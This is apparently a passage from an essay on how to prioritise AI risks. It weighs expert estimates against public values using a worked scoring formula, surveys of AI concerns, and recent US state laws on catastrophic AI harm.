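Sunstein doubts that the studies prove this. The researchers supplied the list of qualities themselves, and people who think a hazard kills many people may rate it badly on every quality. In one of Slovic's lists of 90 hazards, smoking ranked ninth and marijuana 85th, although people choose both. The obvious explanation is that respondents thought smoking killed more people.

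The 1979 study gives Slovic a partial answer, because its experts called nuclear power dreaded and involuntary even though they rated its risk much lower than the lay groups did. If those descriptions merely followed from a high estimate of deaths, the experts should have described nuclear power more favourably. The experts may have been reporting how other people feel, but if not, the result suggests that people can judge these qualities separately from the number of deaths.

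In a 2003 review of Sunstein's book *Risk and Reason*, the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette objects, on moral rather than psychological grounds, to comparing deaths from industrial pollution with deaths from poor diet and lack of exercise. She argues that people have a right to decide what they eat, but a company has no right to impose its waste on them just because the waste is less dangerous than their diet. She also points out that US law limits the nuclear industry's liability, which by her account leaves 98% of the losses from a worst-case accident uncovered. Someone might accept a small risk with full compensation and reasonably refuse the same risk without it.

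The same distinction applies to AI. Someone who asks a chatbot for medical advice has chosen to rely on it, but someone whose insurer uses AI to reject a claim has made no such choice and may not know that AI was involved. An expert who ranked the two uses by expected injuries could rank them equally, while a member of the public could have a good reason to rank the insurer's system as the greater risk.

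Shrader-Frechette considers cost-benefit analysis necessary but not sufficient, and says that her book *Risk and Rationality* (1991) calls for both expert analysis and public deliberation. Sunstein agrees that some deaths are worse than others, and concludes that government should respond "to people's values, not to their errors". They disagree mainly about how much of the public's ranking consists of errors.

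Separating the public's values from its mistakes may be harder than Sunstein allows. In *Fear of Democracy* (2005), Kahan, Slovic and colleagues argue that people form beliefs about risk that fit their cultural worldviews, and that this also helps explain why experts disagree. If they are right, removing public fears from policy would remove values along with mistakes. In *Misfearing* (2006), Sunstein replies that culture influences beliefs through the same limits on human reasoning that produce other errors, so a fear can express someone's culture and still be wrong. In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* (2006), Kahan and Slovic answer that a genuine commitment to democracy rules out simply dismissing such fears.

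So far, cultural conflict seems to matter less for AI than for some other risks. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys, in 2022 and 2023, each of about 500 elected county, city and township officials. Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations about most of AI's harms and benefits. They differed more over what to do. In 2023, 84% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans favoured regulating AI. Party is only a rough measure of worldview, but a strong cultural divide over AI's dangers would probably have shown up in these surveys.

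Sheila Jasanoff, who studies the role of science in government, wants citizens involved before anyone calculates the risks. Her paper *Technologies of Humility* proposes four subjects for governments to examine when dealing with uncertain technologies: framing, vulnerability, distribution and learning. In the case of AI and employment, governments might ask which workers would lose their jobs and how easily they could recover. They might also ask whether the number of jobs is the right thing to measure, since some people may care more about wages or about who decides to automate.

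An agency that consults everyone still has to decide what to fund, and the public's ranking can't settle that alone, because it varies between surveys. Job loss came sixth of seven concerns in one US survey and first of 20 in another. Someone who shares Jasanoff's view could reply that the reasons behind a ranking matter more than the ranks, and that a regulator can learn those reasons only by asking people. Jasanoff also argues that insisting on the authority of science won't restore trust in government, and that such trust depends partly on listening to dissenting views and admitting what science can't settle.

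### Dividing the work

A common compromise is for experts to estimate the facts while the public decides how much each kind of harm matters. In its simplest form,

priority = likelihood × Σ(weight × harm).

Experts estimate how likely each event is and how much harm of each kind it would do. The public chooses a weight for each kind of harm, and the weights add up to 1. The formula multiplies each harm by its weight, adds the results and multiplies the total by the likelihood.

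The estimates below are invented, with harms on a scale from 0 to 10. The events are similar to three of the scenarios Gruetzemacher's team used.

| Event | Likelihood | Deaths and injuries | Lost livelihoods | Lost liberty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on power grids | 30% | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Widespread job losses | 50% | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| Routine mass surveillance | 80% | 0 | 1 | 8 |

Suppose that a public gives a weight of 0.6 to the kind of harm it cares about most and 0.2 to each of the others. If it cares most about deaths and injuries, the cyberattack's priority is

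0.3 × (0.6 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.2 × 1) = 1.80.

The table shows every event's priority under each choice of weights.

| Event | Deaths matter most | Livelihoods matter most | Liberty matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on power grids | 1.80 (1st) | 1.44 (3rd) | 0.96 (3rd) |
| Widespread job losses | 1.40 (3rd) | 3.00 (1st) | 1.60 (2nd) |
| Routine mass surveillance | 1.44 (2nd) | 1.76 (2nd) | 4.00 (1st) |

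Each event ranks first under one set of weights, even though the experts' estimates stay the same. None of the three publics would be making a mistake that better information could correct.

The US Environmental Protection Agency has tried a small version of this. Sunstein reports that when the agency assessed limits on arsenic in drinking water, one of its calculations raised the value of the risk by 7% because people had not chosen the exposure and couldn't control it. An adjustment that small changes only close decisions. In the column where deaths matter most, a 7% increase raises the priority of surveillance to 1.54, still well below the cyberattack's 1.80.

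### Why the split is hard to keep

Someone has to choose the criteria before the public can weight them. If the experts who designed the table above had left out lost liberty, surveillance would have ranked last whatever weights the public gave to deaths and livelihoods. The experts would in effect have given liberty no weight, without saying so. Citizens could choose the criteria too, as Jasanoff's emphasis on framing suggests, but then the experts would have to score things like dignity or trust, which they may have no good way to measure.

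Some objections can't be scored as one more factor in the formula. Because the formula adds harms together, a low enough likelihood can outweigh any lack of consent. In Shrader-Frechette's view, some rights limit what a government may permit and are not just another quantity to balance. A regulator could respect those limits by first ruling out certain uses of AI, then applying the formula to the rest. Experts in probability have no special authority to decide which uses to rule out.

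Multiplying likelihood by harm is also a choice about values. If harm is measured by the number of deaths, the formula gives a 1% chance of a million deaths the same priority as 10,000 certain deaths. Many people would work harder to prevent the possible catastrophe, as the hazard studies found with nuclear power. Others would save the 10,000 first because their deaths are certain.

The experts' half of the job is difficult because they often have to rely on judgment for new AI risks, whereas for car crashes they can count past deaths. In the example, lowering the estimated likelihood of a cyberattack from 30% to 20% reduces its priority from 1.80 to 1.20 when deaths get the most weight, which moves it from first place to last. A modest disagreement between experts can therefore change the order as much as a disagreement over values.

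Real disagreements about probability are much larger. The Forecasting Research Institute selected a concerned group and a sceptical group for their disagreement. The concerned group put the chance of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Replacing one estimate with the other changes the risk's priority by a factor of about 170. A hundredfold increase in the weight the public gives that risk would change its priority less.

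Shrader-Frechette argues that experts lose much of their advantage when they lack records of how often something happens. She cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that in such cases people with doctorates in statistics were as likely to make errors as laypeople. She also writes that risk analyses are typically off by a factor of 10,000 to a million. That figure comes from fields such as toxic exposure, where analysts rely on untested models, and wouldn't apply to a risk with good records. The division of labour should therefore work better for AI-assisted fraud, where banks and police can count cases, than for loss of control.

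Experts bring their own values as well. AI researchers in the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues were less concerned than the British public about whether AI systems can explain their decisions. A researcher who scores the harm done by an unexplained decision may score it low because the lack of an explanation doesn't bother them much, so what looks like an estimate of harm would partly reflect the researcher's values. Some experts also work for the companies whose products they would judge.

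The surveys also can't easily separate how much damage people expect from how bad they think that damage would be. The impact scale used by Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran from "negligible" to "catastrophic", so each answer combined the two. Under the division of labour, experts would estimate the damage and the public would judge how bad it is, but the survey recorded only the combined answer.

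Even so, the formula can help people find out what they disagree about. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest studying a risk's causes when the dispute is over likelihood, and the chain of events that would follow when it is over impact. If people share estimates and still disagree, more research is unlikely to help, and the decision belongs to voters and their representatives.

### What the survey teams recommend

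Gruetzemacher and colleagues call for balanced effort across all seven classes of risk because they found that both experts and voters hold more complicated views than the public argument between "near-term" and "long-term" camps suggests. A policy that served only one camp would leave many concerns unaddressed.

This is a sensible warning against neglecting whole areas, but it doesn't establish how much effort each area should get. The researchers' environmental class contains only one scenario, the climate effects of AI's energy use, while their existential class contains three. Equal effort for each class would give that one scenario as much as dystopia, the collapse of civilisation and extinction combined. The researchers presumably don't mean equal shares when they write of "carefully" balancing effort, but a government would still need a way to set the shares.

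O'Donovan and colleagues want policymakers and researchers to work together on social and technical risks that already clearly concern the public, rather than speculate about future ones. Researchers and the British public chose the same top three harms, so this work would probably begin with false information, misuse of personal data and cybercrime. Neither group would have to give up its own priorities for the work to start.

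Experts in the survey also shared some of the concerns that Slovic and Shrader-Frechette associate with the public. A large majority of the researchers worried that AI's risks and benefits would be distributed unequally, and almost all thought regulators should consider AI's effects on different groups. Two-thirds thought the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' real-world effects.

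But agreement that a harm is worrying doesn't show it is the largest, and a policy based on existing concerns would be slow to deal with a danger that hasn't happened yet. It could also neglect a harm that matters greatly to fewer people. Job loss was outside the top four for both the researchers and the British public, so such a policy might address it later, even though the workers affected could lose far more than most victims of cybercrime.

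### State laws on catastrophic harm

Several US states have passed laws for the companies that build the most powerful AI systems. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires frameworks and sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028.

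All three laws centre on catastrophic harm. Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, through one of several routes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Lost wages are not property damage, so AI could eliminate a million jobs without coming near the threshold.

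The laws therefore don't address job loss, which ranked first in Anthropic's survey of Americans in late 2025. They do address human control of AI, which the public also wants. In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, about as many adults thought it highly important for government to ensure this control as to protect workers.

Although the laws for the largest developers concentrate on catastrophe, states have also passed narrower laws on other risks, including misinformation and loss of privacy. Hatz and colleagues report that state legislators introduced 191 AI bills in 2023 and enacted 14. Six states limited the use of AI to profile people, and three passed laws on AI-generated content in political advertising.

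Expert opinion explains part of this focus. Pew's experts put job loss last of seven concerns, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts thought a large AI disaster by 2050 much more likely than the public did. But Pew's experts put inaccurate information first, which isn't the main subject of these laws. Existential risk came only sixteenth among the main worries of researchers in the UCL survey. The laws match the priorities of people who specialise in catastrophic risk better than those of AI researchers in general. Even the specialists in the 2026 Delphi study included unemployment and inequality among the five risks most likely to cause catastrophic harm.

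Legal feasibility probably better explains why job losses are left out. A state can require a few companies to test whether their models could help someone build a weapon, and to report what goes wrong. Job losses come from decisions by thousands of employers over many years, and it may be impossible to tell which AI system caused which redundancy. The usual remedies are retraining, unemployment insurance and taxes, which belong in other laws and cost public money.

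Local officials seem to see the problem this way. Across both waves of the survey by Hatz and colleagues, 48% expected AI to reduce jobs in their communities and 17% expected it to increase them. Seventy-six per cent thought retraining would be beneficial, and 72% thought the same of rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair. But 58% opposed a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. These officials don't write state laws, but their answers suggest that the developer laws omit jobs for reasons other than indifference.

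Feasibility is only a partial explanation, however. A state could require large employers to report layoffs caused by AI, much as it requires developers to report safety incidents. Such a rule would affect many more businesses, and they would have reason to resist it.

Lobbying has probably influenced how strict the developer laws are more than which risks they cover. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, after several AI companies and investors campaigned against it. That bill also dealt with catastrophic harm, so lawmakers were already focused on catastrophe before the companies won weaker rules. The companies may still prefer that focus to the alternatives, because a safety framework costs a large developer little, whereas a law that discouraged employers from replacing workers with AI would reduce its sales.
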